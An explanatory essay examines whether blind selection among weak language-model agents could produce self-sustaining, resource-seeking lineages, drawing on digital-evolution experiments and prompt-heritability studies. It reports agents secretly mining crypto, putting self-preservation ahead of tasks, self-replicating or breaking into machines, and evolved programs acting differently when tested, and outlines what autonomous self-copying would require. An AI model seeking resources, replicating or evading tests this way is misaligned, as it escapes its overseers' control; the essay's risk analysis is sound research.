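# Can blind selection among weak language model agents produce self-sustaining resource seeking?

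## What is being asked, and what would a self-sustaining lineage need?

A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, instructions and stored text, so that it can act over many steps, such as reading mail, writing a program or sending a bill. Suppose somebody starts a thousand cheap ones. Each agent rents a small server, does odd jobs online for money, and works from a page of instructions that differs from the others by a sentence or two. About forty of the pages happen to contain a line like "send the invoice before starting the work", included because it sounded businesslike. Agents with that line usually have money in the account when the server bill arrives, and a good many of the others don't. A maintenance script looks for servers that have shut down and refills each one with the files of an agent that is still running, rewording a few sentences. After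 some months, most of the thousand agents descend from a handful that billed before starting work, and their instructions have accumulated other rewordings that happened to bring in money.

In blind selection, differences in survival and copying change a population without anyone, including the agents, aiming at the result. Here, nobody wanted agents that were good at keeping themselves supplied with computing power, and no agent worked out that it should be. The open questions are whether this could happen among real agents of modest ability, and whether it could continue after the owner stopped paying and the script stopped running.

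Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made an early case that selfish traits can spread among AI systems without anyone engineering them. In his account, though, companies and governments do most of the selecting by adopting the agents that work best, which tend to be those with weaker scruples. A 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose abstract The Living Library reprints, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the breeder scenarios with domestication and the ecosystem scenarios with "blind selection" or "going feral".

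The thousand agents don't fit neatly into either category. Their owner controls the copying through the script but never chose the trait that spread, so selection can be blind in its aim even when a person owns the servers.

### What an agent consists of

OpenClaw, free software by the developer Peter Steinberger that became popular in early 2026, shows the parts clearly. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* explains that the software gives an existing AI model the means to run commands and handle files, but is not a model itself. During set-up, the magazine's reporter picked a name, a personality and then a model to serve as the "brain". The reporter chose Claude, and ChatGPT was another option.

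An agent has a base model, which generates its text and commands. An outside company usually runs the model and charges for each use, and many agents can share one. Software around the base model passes messages in, carries out the commands that come back, and wakes the agent at intervals. The interval is about thirty minutes, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents* by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents. Agents on the same base model differ in their agent files, which are prompts, memory notes and settings.

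In OpenClaw most of these are plain text, listed in the project's documentation, *Agent workspace*. SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and IDENTITY.md its name and "vibe". AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, including how to use memory. Daily logs record what happened, MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions worth keeping, and a folder of skills holds instructions for particular tasks. The software loads the persona and operating instructions at the start of every session, so editing a sentence in SOUL.md can change what the agent does next without changing the base model. Agents can edit the files themselves. At Bau Lab, some agents set up an e-mail system and wrote down the procedure so they would still have it after a restart.

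A viable copy of the agent has to run and be able to produce working copies of its own, so it needs an account, a server and a way to pay, as well as the agent's files. The documentation recommends keeping the workspace in a version-control repository, and moving it to a new machine only requires cloning that repository and changing a setting. But the passwords, the account details for the base model and the main configuration are in a separate directory, which the documentation warns users to keep out of the repository. A clone of the workspace alone therefore has the agent's persona and memories but cannot call a model.

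### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the standard test for whether natural selection can operate on something. It reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. The population changes as long as all three hold.

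The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that the last principle is slightly wrong, because the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproduction after that. With this correction, the conditions apply to the thousand agents as follows.

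| Condition | What meets it in the example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | The instructions differ by a sentence or two | Every agent runs the same files |
| Heredity | The script copies files, so a copy of an early biller usually bills early | The rewording is so heavy that a copy resembles its parent no more than any other agent |
| Differential reproduction | Early billers stay online and serve as templates more often | The script refills every server from one master copy |

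These conditions are weaker than people tend to expect. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and said explicitly that cultural inheritance would qualify, so text files can qualify too. He also didn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, selection can act on two kinds of agent that don't compete for the same customers, if one kind is copied sooner.

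Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, and that offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble individuals picked at random. The second requirement is lenient, but it still limits variation. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) makes explicit that change needs variation, but that changes cannot accumulate if there is too much of it. We should measure how closely a real agent's copies resemble it rather than assume it.

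Copying matters as much as survival does. If the script did not exist and nine hundred agents ran out of money, the remaining hundred would still bill early more often than the original thousand. Godfrey-Smith calls this culling and concludes that it is part of natural selection but not sufficient on its own. Culling can only keep variants that already exist. With copying, a second helpful sentence can appear by chance in a file that already has the first.

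Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the example in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They set up populations of twenty agents that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. The simulation removed agents that went bankrupt and replaced them with reworded copies of profitable ones. The experimenters arranged for all three conditions to hold, and the populations changed. The experiment shows that files like these can evolve, but because the agents were doing arithmetic for play money, it leaves open whether agents would evolve to fend for themselves.

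### Two further conditions

Lewontin's conditions guarantee change in whatever trait affects copying, which in most present-day settings would be a trait such as pleasing the owner. The question about lineages that acquire computing power adds the condition that the favoured trait must be resource seeking, meaning behaviour that regularly obtains computing power or the money to buy it. The agent need not represent this as a goal. The invoice line in the example counts because of its effect on the account balance, even though it never mentions servers or survival.

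Selection depends on how agents do relative to one another, so a population can evolve quickly while it dies out. If agents that bill early leave half a viable copy each on average and the rest leave a fifth, early billing will spread even as the population shrinks to zero. Every agent eventually stops, for example when a price rises or a provider closes an account, so a lineage (an agent, its copies, their copies and so on) lasts only if its members leave at least one viable copy each on average. A self-sustaining lineage must do this without continued human support.

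Nearly all the money in question comes from people, but only some of it counts as support. An owner who tops up an agent's account or maintains the copying script is supporting it in this sense, while a customer who pays for a finished job is not. If the thousand agents lost the script, billing early would no longer be enough. Some agent would have to rent a second server, move its files there and fund the copy, and its instructions would have to lead it to do so repeatedly.

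*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the requirement into stages. To break even, an agent's expected revenue must first cover model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. An agent that breaks even still depends on a single host, and shutting down that host ends the agent no matter how much money it has. It must therefore also start new copies faster than others take them down. The paper describes persistence at that stage as belonging to the lineage rather than to any one machine.

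Two of the collected figures illustrate the break-even stage. One agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and one cheap model costs about a dollar an hour to run under some configurations, or about $168 a week. These are different systems, so the difference between the figures doesn't establish a profit margin for either. But if a single agent had both that income and that running cost, it would have about $32 a week to cover the server, fees, failures and eventually a copy of itself.

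Rana and Singh (2026) reach a similar list in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, which approaches the question from regulation. Their list includes copying, heritable files, variation and selection, and adds access to the outside world through means such as browsers and cloud services. Access matters here because an agent confined to a sandbox could meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still never obtain any money. They suggest that auditors ask of a deployment, "Can this system become a lineage?"

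### Three routes to the same behaviour

An agent may hoard computing power because of planning, training or selection, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour alone.

With planning, somebody intends the result. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes an imaginary Agent A that starts with $50, completes a $40 programming job at a cost of $30, and keeps going. Its creator has instructed it to copy itself whenever its balance passes $150. Agent A has noticed that it wastes money on circular debugging, so it leaves the copy a note to log every attempted fix and check the log before trying another. A person designed the copying, and the agent designed the improvement. People can also design in the drive to survive. Bankless describes the Automaton, a real open-source agent template that monitors its own wallet, economises when funds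 run low and stops when they reach zero. Survival is its stated design goal, so an Automaton that seeks money is behaving as its makers intended.

A disposition that comes from training is already in the base model. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was surprised to catch an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining while it was still in training. *OpenLife* (2026) cites an experiment by Masumori and Ikegami in which language model agents lived in a simulated world with scarce resources. Some put their own preservation ahead of their assigned task, to the point of attacking competitors. Neither case needed a long line of copies that had outlived their rivals. People sometimes loosely call training selection too, because it strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, but it works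 by adjusting a model's weights, typically against a score that somebody chose, and does not depend on which agents survive.

Selection among agents is the remaining route, and the only one at issue here. It differs from the other routes in that the trait becomes more common over the generations because its carriers leave more copies. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the copying and rewording but choosing at random which agents to remove and which to copy. If resource seeking still spreads, something other than selection is causing it. Pilgrim and colleagues ran this kind of comparison alongside their two markets.

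In practice the routes mix. Some of Agent A's imaginary descendants bid on jobs that are too hard and go broke, while others bid low and multiply, so selection acts on variants that agents produced deliberately. Godfrey-Smith seems right that selection still operates in such cases but explains less of the outcome than it would if the variation were random. One route can also make another possible. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do it. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible, because a system that can copy itself with heritable changes no longer needs anybody's script.

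### What "weak" means

A weak agent here is one too limited to plan and carry out its own long-term survival. "Weak" refers only to that ability, so an agent could write excellent software and still be weak if it would forget to renew its server.

Weak agents are of particular interest because blind selection has most to contribute where agents plan badly. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares mathematical models of how a population adjusts after its environment changes. In the Darwinian model, each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as better-suited individuals become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they are rare to begin with. In a Lamarckian model, individuals also pass on what they have learned, and in an agent-directed model they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When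 learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. If real agents behave anything like this, capable ones will usually have secured a steady income by planning long before blind selection could have produced the same result.

What counts as a weak agent keeps changing. According to the essay about Agent A, agents could not yet survive alone because they got stuck, wasted money repeating themselves and needed a person to free them. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues still saw long-run reliability as a central obstacle, since small early errors spread through later work, and they noted that agents often damage working behaviour when they try to improve themselves. They also cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. That figure dates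 from October 2025 and no longer describes the best agents. Completing a project is very different from staying solvent for a year, and Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark compares an agent's earnings with its running costs. Still, an agent that counted as strong when they wrote may be ordinary now. Weak agents will probably remain in use, though, because anyone who wants a thousand agents has a good reason to buy the cheapest model that is good enough.

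A lack of information can also stop an agent from planning. The agents in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a fairly capable model, but the experimenters never told them how the market paid, gave them no feedback and left them no memory of earlier rounds, so they had no basis for a plan.

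## What has blind selection produced in digital evolution experiments?

Digital evolution experiments run populations of small self-copying programs on a computer and let copying errors accumulate. The programs are far simpler than any language model, and some are only 32 bytes long. They can't plan and nobody trains them, so if they come to gather resources or take resources from one another, only selection and chance can explain it.

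### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, introduced Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray, a biologist, wrote the first program by hand while debugging the simulator and gave it no ability except copying itself. It is 80 instructions long, and *The Tierran Ancestor* (Ray, 1995) explains how it works:

1. The program searches memory for the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
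2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the copy a processor of its own. The parent then goes back to step 2.

Tierra's operating system gives each program a slice of processor time in turn. It also introduces mutations, meaning any changes to inherited material between a program and its copy. It flips a random bit somewhere in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and bits in new copies about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so the oldest usually go first, but a program that makes errors moves forward. The system doesn't score programs for any other quality.

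The first program and its copies fill the memory after about 400,000 instructions have been executed, by which time there are about 375 of them. Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions. Ray traced one kind to a single flipped bit. The copying routine starts with the marker 1100, and the flip turns this into 1110, the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring have no copying routine.

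A 45-instruction program in Tierra can reproduce without its own copying routine by running a neighbour's. Tierra lets programs read and run each other's memory but not overwrite it, so the parasite's search for a copying routine continues into nearby memory and finds the host's. The parasite is quicker to copy because it is short, so it spreads at its hosts' expense where conditions favour small programs. Once hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, the errors move them up the reaper's queue for deletion, and the hosts recover.

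Ray then found 79-instruction programs that resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite that got around the resistance. The most relevant case here is the hyper-parasite, as Ray called it. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite, and the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. This is a very literal form of resource seeking, and it arose in a program of only 80 instructions. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. Next came programs that could copy themselves only beside similar neighbours, and then 27-instruction cheaters that exploited those programs.

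The first parasites also appeared quickly. A program takes about 813 instructions to copy itself, so a population of 375 needs roughly 300,000 instructions to replace itself once. A few million instructions is therefore roughly ten generations. A trait that needs only one mutation can appear that fast if the environment already rewards it.

### Stepping stones in Avida

Most useful abilities need more than one mutation. Researchers can study how such abilities evolve using Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Avida's main addition was bonus processor time for programs that perform computational tasks, which makes those programs replicate faster.

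In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to test whether selection could produce complex features. Their world had room for 3,600 programs. Each new copy replaced whatever was in its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it. The first program was written by hand and had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each copy of it had an average of 0.225 mutations.

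A program could also read in two strings of bits, combine them and output the result. If the output was correct for one of nine logic functions, the program received processor time faster. The only logic operation in the instruction set was NAND ("not and"), so a program had to build the other functions from it. The easiest functions doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree. It needs at least five NAND operations and multiplied the speed by 32.

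EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations, in runs of about 15,900 generations. In the population that the researchers followed most closely, it appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent. Of those 111 changes, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference to fitness and 18 were harmful. The change immediately before EQU appeared was harmful. It removed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed it in the first program in that line that could perform EQU, the program lost EQU. That program had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also used for simpler functions.

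In the control experiment, the researchers rewarded only EQU. It evolved in none of the 50 populations, even though they tried more variants on average than those in the main experiment (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Withdrawing the reward for one or two simpler functions had little effect, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. EQU could evolve by many routes, as long as enough of the intermediate steps were rewarded.

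Biologists call the relation between inherited variants and their fitness a fitness landscape, and its shape matters for the thousand agents in the invoice example. Billing early helps an agent immediately. To copy itself to a new server without the owner's script, an agent must take several steps that may be worthless separately. An empty second server only adds a bill, and a copy without the account details is useless. If only the complete sequence helps, the agents are in the same position as the 50 populations that never evolved EQU. But some steps might be useful on their own for ordinary reasons. A spare server keeps a business online during an outage, for instance, and well-kept account details shorten a restart. Nobody has measured how many of the steps are useful on their own.

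Avida is also closer to breeding than Tierra is, because the researchers chose to reward EQU, even though nobody chose the 111 changes. No one would double a real agent's income each time it got closer to independence.

### Copying code that arose from random bytes

Tierra and Avida both start from a hand-written program that copies itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts without one. It fills a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treats each string as a program in BFF, a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language. The software repeatedly takes two strings at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, cuts it in half and puts both halves back. BFF programs can rewrite themselves, so running a pair can change either half. There is no reward, and strings are never added or removed, so a string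 can multiply only by overwriting its partner.

In experiments by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They took over about as often when the researchers switched off random mutation. They took over within the first 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, and that random starting strings and mutation were not enough to explain them.

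Two years later, members of the same team corrected this. The original experiment could only detect a self-copier once it had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises one as soon as it exists, and used it to compare the soup with plain random search:

| Method | Programs tested, on average, before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Running the soup | 5 million |
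| Drawing strings completely at random | 29 million |
| Drawing random strings with a better mix of bytes | 94,000 |

In the better mix, about half the bytes were either working instructions or the number 64, which helps a program find where its partner begins. Interaction between programs is therefore not especially good at producing self-copiers. Self-copiers still need interaction to spread, because one that never meets another program has nothing to overwrite. In BFF, the first self-copier appears mostly by luck, and selection matters after that.

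Most first copiers probably fail. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a working self-copier in a soup of random programs, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. In another minimal language, SUBLEQ, self-copiers often took over when planted but never arose on their own, even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. A modified version of the language allowed a 25-byte copier, but none arose there either. The copiers that did arise in other languages were much shorter. It seems that the first copier can arise by chance only if a very short one is possible.

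### Copying and problem-solving in the same 32 bytes

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined a random start with Avida-like tasks. They began with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, written in the instruction set of the Z80, a 1970s processor. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and assigned each niche a polynomial for its programs to calculate, ranging from simple ones like 2n to cubics like n³ + n² + n.

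In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes replaced at random. The software tests each program on three inputs to set its chance of interacting with a partner. A program that fails has a 30% chance. One that passes has a higher chance, up to 100%, minus a penalty for the number of steps it used. The partner is a neighbour 95% of the time and otherwise comes from anywhere in the population. As in BFF, the software joins the two programs, runs them and cuts them apart. Passing the test only gives a program more chances to interact, so a program that can copy itself will eventually overwrite one that calculates perfectly but cannot copy itself.

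The first copiers to dominate used pairs of instructions that each copied two bytes to the partner program, so the copying code filled the whole program. As these copiers spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could do arithmetic and had no room for arithmetic themselves. Later, they were replaced by copiers that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies an entire block of memory. The new copiers needed as few as four bytes for copying, which left the rest of the program free for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks grew.

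The compact copiers also survived mutation better, so they took over even when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a more elaborate copier with an explicit loop evolved instead. This took much longer, and without tasks the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

The four-byte copier could be so short because the Z80's designers had built most of the copying into the chip. An agent's instructions for copying itself can be short for a similar reason. Writing out every step of renting a server, moving files and setting up payment would take pages, and chance is unlikely to produce pages of correct instructions. But "keep a working spare of yourself on another host" is nine words, and a base model that knows how to do it can fill in the rest. How easily chance can produce a self-copying agent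 therefore depends heavily on the base model and its tools. A weak agent probably needs longer instructions, unless somebody has given it a command that duplicates a whole server.

Isolated populations failed to solve hard tasks. Cicala and colleagues ran each polynomial separately with all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as a single niche had. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, and giving partial credit for near misses made no significant difference. Connected niches did much better with the same total number of programs, provided that exchange between them was rare. With no exchange they solved only linear polynomials, and when half of all pairings were random, they did worse on the harder tasks. A program that had solved an easier polynomial could move into another niche and serve as the starting point for a harder one, so the layout of the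 world provided stepping stones without anyone having to arrange the tasks in order.

In a variation on the experiment, populations solved each cubic task in 21 to 31% of runs when the software did the copying, which left all 32 bytes of a program free for arithmetic. When programs had to copy themselves, populations solved each task in 4 to 7% of runs. If agents are similar, complicated ways of earning money are more likely to evolve while an owner is still running the copying script than once the population has to support itself.

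The penalty for using many steps applied only during tests, and it led many programs to evolve an instruction to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently in tests than in real interactions. One of the processor's registers always held zero in a real interaction, but during a test it held the test input, which was nearly always nonzero. Some programs evolved to check this register and skip copying when it would be wasted. A 32-byte program is too small to know that it is being tested, and selection favored the check because it saved processor steps.

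### Foraging without a reward

The programs described so far compete for memory and processor time, which is different from moving around to find resources. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated worlds with populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent is a small neural network, not a language model, and has no memory of earlier steps. It has 10,000 to 25,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in the language models that other researchers have tried to evolve.

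The agents live on a grid and need water, energy and biomass. Energy slowly regrows on loose biomass, but the total amount of biomass never changes. An agent that has collected enough can take a "reproduce" action, which creates a copy with small random changes to its network. The agents have no reward function and do not learn during their lives. An agent that runs out of water or energy soon dies, and its resources fall to the ground.

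One of the worlds is a beach. At first, agents that wander out of the water cannot find their way back, so they die on land and leave their biomass there. This gradually drains the water of biomass, and the population shrinks. In a typical medium-sized world, the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. When agents had a compass, the same decline began, but after about 150,000 steps some were travelling inland to eat and returning to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach of biomass. The population then stayed stable until the run ended at two million steps.

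With a compass, this long-range gathering evolved in all four runs at each of the three largest world sizes, and in two of four runs at the smallest. Without a compass, it evolved in one of 20 runs, and every population in the four smaller world sizes went extinct. World size also affected extinction independently of the compass. In a larger set of 192 runs, populations in small worlds went extinct at about 25 times the rate of those in worlds with 16 times the area. Small populations are more likely to die out by chance, and they also produce fewer mutations that might save them.

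The evidence for predation is weaker. Sighted agents rarely attacked, and about three quarters of their attacks killed something. In the larger worlds, blind agents attacked more often and usually killed less per attack. But in some of the smaller worlds, blind agents had the higher kill rate, because they sometimes crowded together and a single attack hits nine cells. Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge that such factors make the cause hard to determine. A high kill rate also doesn't establish that the killers ate what their victims dropped.

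The gathering result is still the closest example in this literature to self-sustaining resource seeking. Agents that could not plan and had no goal evolved to make regular trips for resources because those that did left more offspring.

### What the experimenters supplied

Each of these worlds gives its inhabitants things that an agent on the internet would have to obtain for itself, so these results don't show that such agents will do the same.

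| World | Source of copying | What keeps programs running |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A hand-written first program | Free processor time in turn |
| Avida | A hand-written first program | Free processor time, and more for solving logic tasks |
| BFF | Arises from random code | Free execution whenever the software picks a program |
| Z80 niches | Arises from random code, often using a built-in block copy | Free execution, and more of it for correct answers |
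| 60,000-agent world | A built-in "reproduce" action | Food that regrows |

The most important difference is probably that programs in these worlds run for free. A useless program in Tierra still gets its turn on the processor until the reaper removes it, whereas a language model agent is charged for every call to its base model, even if it does nothing useful. None of these worlds has an outside provider that can raise the price or close the account. Agents did not have to pay for their own computing until Spore.fun, a public trial with language model agents.

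The worlds are also unusually tolerant of errors. Ray designed a special language for Tierra because almost any random change to a working program in ordinary machine code seemed likely to break it, and he suspected that such code might not support much evolution. The Z80 experiments suggest that he was too pessimistic, but their emulator helps by wrapping every memory address around to a valid one, so a program with a wrong address usually keeps running. Ray also used a simulated computer because programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate.

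Time and cost are also obstacles. The Avida runs lasted about 15,900 generations, which would take about 305 years if agents copied themselves once a week and nearly two years if they did so once an hour. A population in the main Avida experiment tried 12.2 million variants on average. Running each variant for one hour, at the dollar an hour that one cheap language model costs to run, would cost about $12 million. More than half of the Avida populations still failed to evolve EQU.

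These figures are for EQU, a trait that took dozens of random changes or more. Tierra's parasites took one change and about ten generations. Early billing is more like the parasites, because it needs only one sentence and brings in money at once. A complete set of habits for surviving without an owner looks more like EQU. The comparison may also overstate how long agents would need, because a language model rewording a file makes larger and more sensible changes than a random bit flip.

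### Why novelty runs out

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new things indefinitely, and artificial-life researchers disagree about whether any digital world has achieved it. Tierra and Avida tended to produce a burst of novelty and then mostly variations on it. In Ray's long Tierra runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within another one or two million executed instructions. The communities of longer programs kept changing, but Ray never saw one shift to a much larger or smaller range of sizes and stay there.

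One explanation is that the worlds are too poor. This is almost true by construction in Avida, where there is nothing left to reward once a program performs all nine functions. Cicala and colleagues attribute the ceiling in their experiment to the 32-byte limit and the programs' inability to cooperate. Yet when they increased the number of niches to 64, programs of the same length reached sixth-degree polynomials, so a richer set of tasks raised the ceiling. The results from Bejjani and colleagues also fit this explanation, since some behaviours appeared reliably only in large worlds.

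Others think rivals matter more, because competitors that keep adapting create new problems after an unchanging world can run out of them. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a 2014 study using Avida, supports this view. Tierra is loosely consistent with it, because parasites and their counter-parasites flourished in runs that favoured small programs, and Ray recorded the longest standstills in runs that did not favour them.

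Copying errors could also limit how long programs can grow. Longer programs collect more mutations per copy, so at a fixed error rate, hardly any copies are faithful beyond a certain length. A richer environment would not remove this limit. Two of Ray's communities died out shortly after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and Ray suspected that copying errors were the reason.

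The experiments may also have been too short. Ray's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions at about a million a minute, which took roughly two days of computing. One of the 2024 Google experiments executed about that many similarly simple instructions every second. Modern experiments have gone much further and still report ceilings, so short runs cannot be the whole explanation, but the early evidence for a plateau was weaker than its reputation suggests.

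If poor worlds or a lack of rivals cause the plateau, it gives little reason to expect agents to plateau too, because the internet is enormous and full of people and programs that adapt. If copying errors cause it, agents will reach the same limit wherever they run, at a point that depends on how accurately they copy their files. Resource seeking does not require endless novelty, so the plateau does not rule it out in either case. Tierra's first parasites, for example, were running other programs' code long before any plateau began.

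## What does a language model agent pass on to its copies?

A program in Tierra passes on only its code. A language model agent could pass on several parts. Some are copied more accurately than others, and some don't vary between agents.

| Candidate | How exactly it copies | Differences it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Perfectly, for anyone who has the file | Almost any, but none among agents that rent the same model |
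| System prompt | Perfectly as a file, loosely if a language model rewrites it | Priorities, tone, and habits such as billing early |
| Memory files | Perfectly as files, with losses if an agent summarises them | Facts, techniques, contacts and mistakes |
| Tools and skills | Perfectly, though a copy may lack the accounts they need | Abilities that the base model lacks or uses unreliably |
| A persona rebuilt on another model | Approximately | Manner and stated values |

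A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine most of what an agent can do. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), models wrote the programs that produced their successors, which inherited harmless mutations. But an agent that rents its base model never has the weights, so it cannot pass them on.

An agent can pass on the setting that names its base model. In a population with several base models, that setting can matter more than the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, simulated a social network of agents and rotated which model ran which persona. With four models, the base model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the persona explained 5.6%. The same persona drew 23% fewer comments per post when run on Magistral Small than on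 gpt-oss-20b.

A copy can also inherit a file without using it. According to Bau Lab's account of OpenClaw, agents read MEMORY.md and their daily logs because of an instruction in AGENTS.md. If a copy's AGENTS.md had lost that instruction, the copy would still have its parent's memory files but would not read them.

### Heritability and the breeder's equation

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait among agents that is passed on to their copies, from 0 to 1. A researcher can estimate it by plotting each copy's value for the trait against its parent's and measuring the slope. If parents that buy 10 units more computing power than average have copies that buy 2 units more than average, the heritability is 0.2. The estimate is reliable only if parents and copies have no other reason to be alike, such as sharing a customer.

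The breeder's equation uses heritability to predict how far one round of selection will move a population:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average trait value of the agents that leave copies and that of the whole population. R is the resulting change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability is written as h², and the square is only a convention.

Suppose agents buy an average of 20 units of computing power a week, and the survivors that leave copies buy an average of 24, so the difference, S, is 4. If heritability is 0.2, the next generation gains 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units and averages 20.8. If heritability is 0.02, the same survivors produce a gain of only 0.08 units and an average of 20.08. With one generation a week and the same strength of selection throughout, raising the average by 4 units would take five weeks in the first case and fifty weeks in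 the second.

The equation assumes that copying doesn't itself push the trait up or down. It also shows why the survivors' success is weak evidence about the next generation. When heritability is 0.02, their copies inherit only 2% of their advantage.

Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, measured something close to heritability in agents that played a negotiation game and differed only in their prompts. To make a child, their software combined one agent's prompt with sample replies from a second agent, the donor, with a target of 30% of the donor's behaviour. They then tested the child in eight scripted situations and scored it from 0 (acts like the first agent) to 1 (acts like the donor).

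When a language model rewrote the whole prompt, the request moved the child only 0.10 towards the donor. When the model condensed the donor's replies into short rules, which the software added to the unchanged prompt, the child moved 0.33. Paraphrasing alone had a larger effect than the request to rewrite, as a prompt that the model reworded without seeing any of the donor's replies was still 0.39 of the way along the scale.

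After 40 generations, the final population in all three runs with added rules scored better on average than the best starting agent. None of the three runs with free rewriting reached that level. Those populations did improve, but only because the software kept removing their worst prompts, which Godfrey-Smith calls culling. Chong and colleagues used one small model and one game, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or games. Free rewriting doesn't always destroy heritability. Pilgrim and colleagues also had a model rewrite whole prompts, and their populations still adapted. An instruction to show one's working may survive a paraphrase better than a negotiating style does.

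### Why copies may not resemble their parents

An agent can behave differently from its parent even if its files are a perfect copy, because a language model's output is partly random. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, giving each model 10 prompts 100 times each.

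| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Base model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Random sampling | 11% | 34% |

If every agent shares one base model, the second row no longer applies, and differences between prompts account for about four fifths of the remaining variation in originality and less than a third of the remaining variation in the number of ideas. These shares are upper limits on heritability for a single response. Heritability in real lineages would probably be lower, because several of the ten prompts used deliberately different strategies, whereas a reworded copy differs from its parent by a sentence or two.

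However, chance averages out over many decisions. If we scored agents on their average number of ideas over ten responses, the prompts' share of the variation in scores would rise from under a third to about four fifths. So random sampling should matter most when a single decision determines whether an agent survives, such as whether it renews its server.

Chance differences between agents can also look like stable traits. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which language models drove the cars. Some drivers seemed to have their own style within a single run, but the differences did not persist from one run to the next. Copying the fastest drivers would therefore not have produced faster drivers in later runs.

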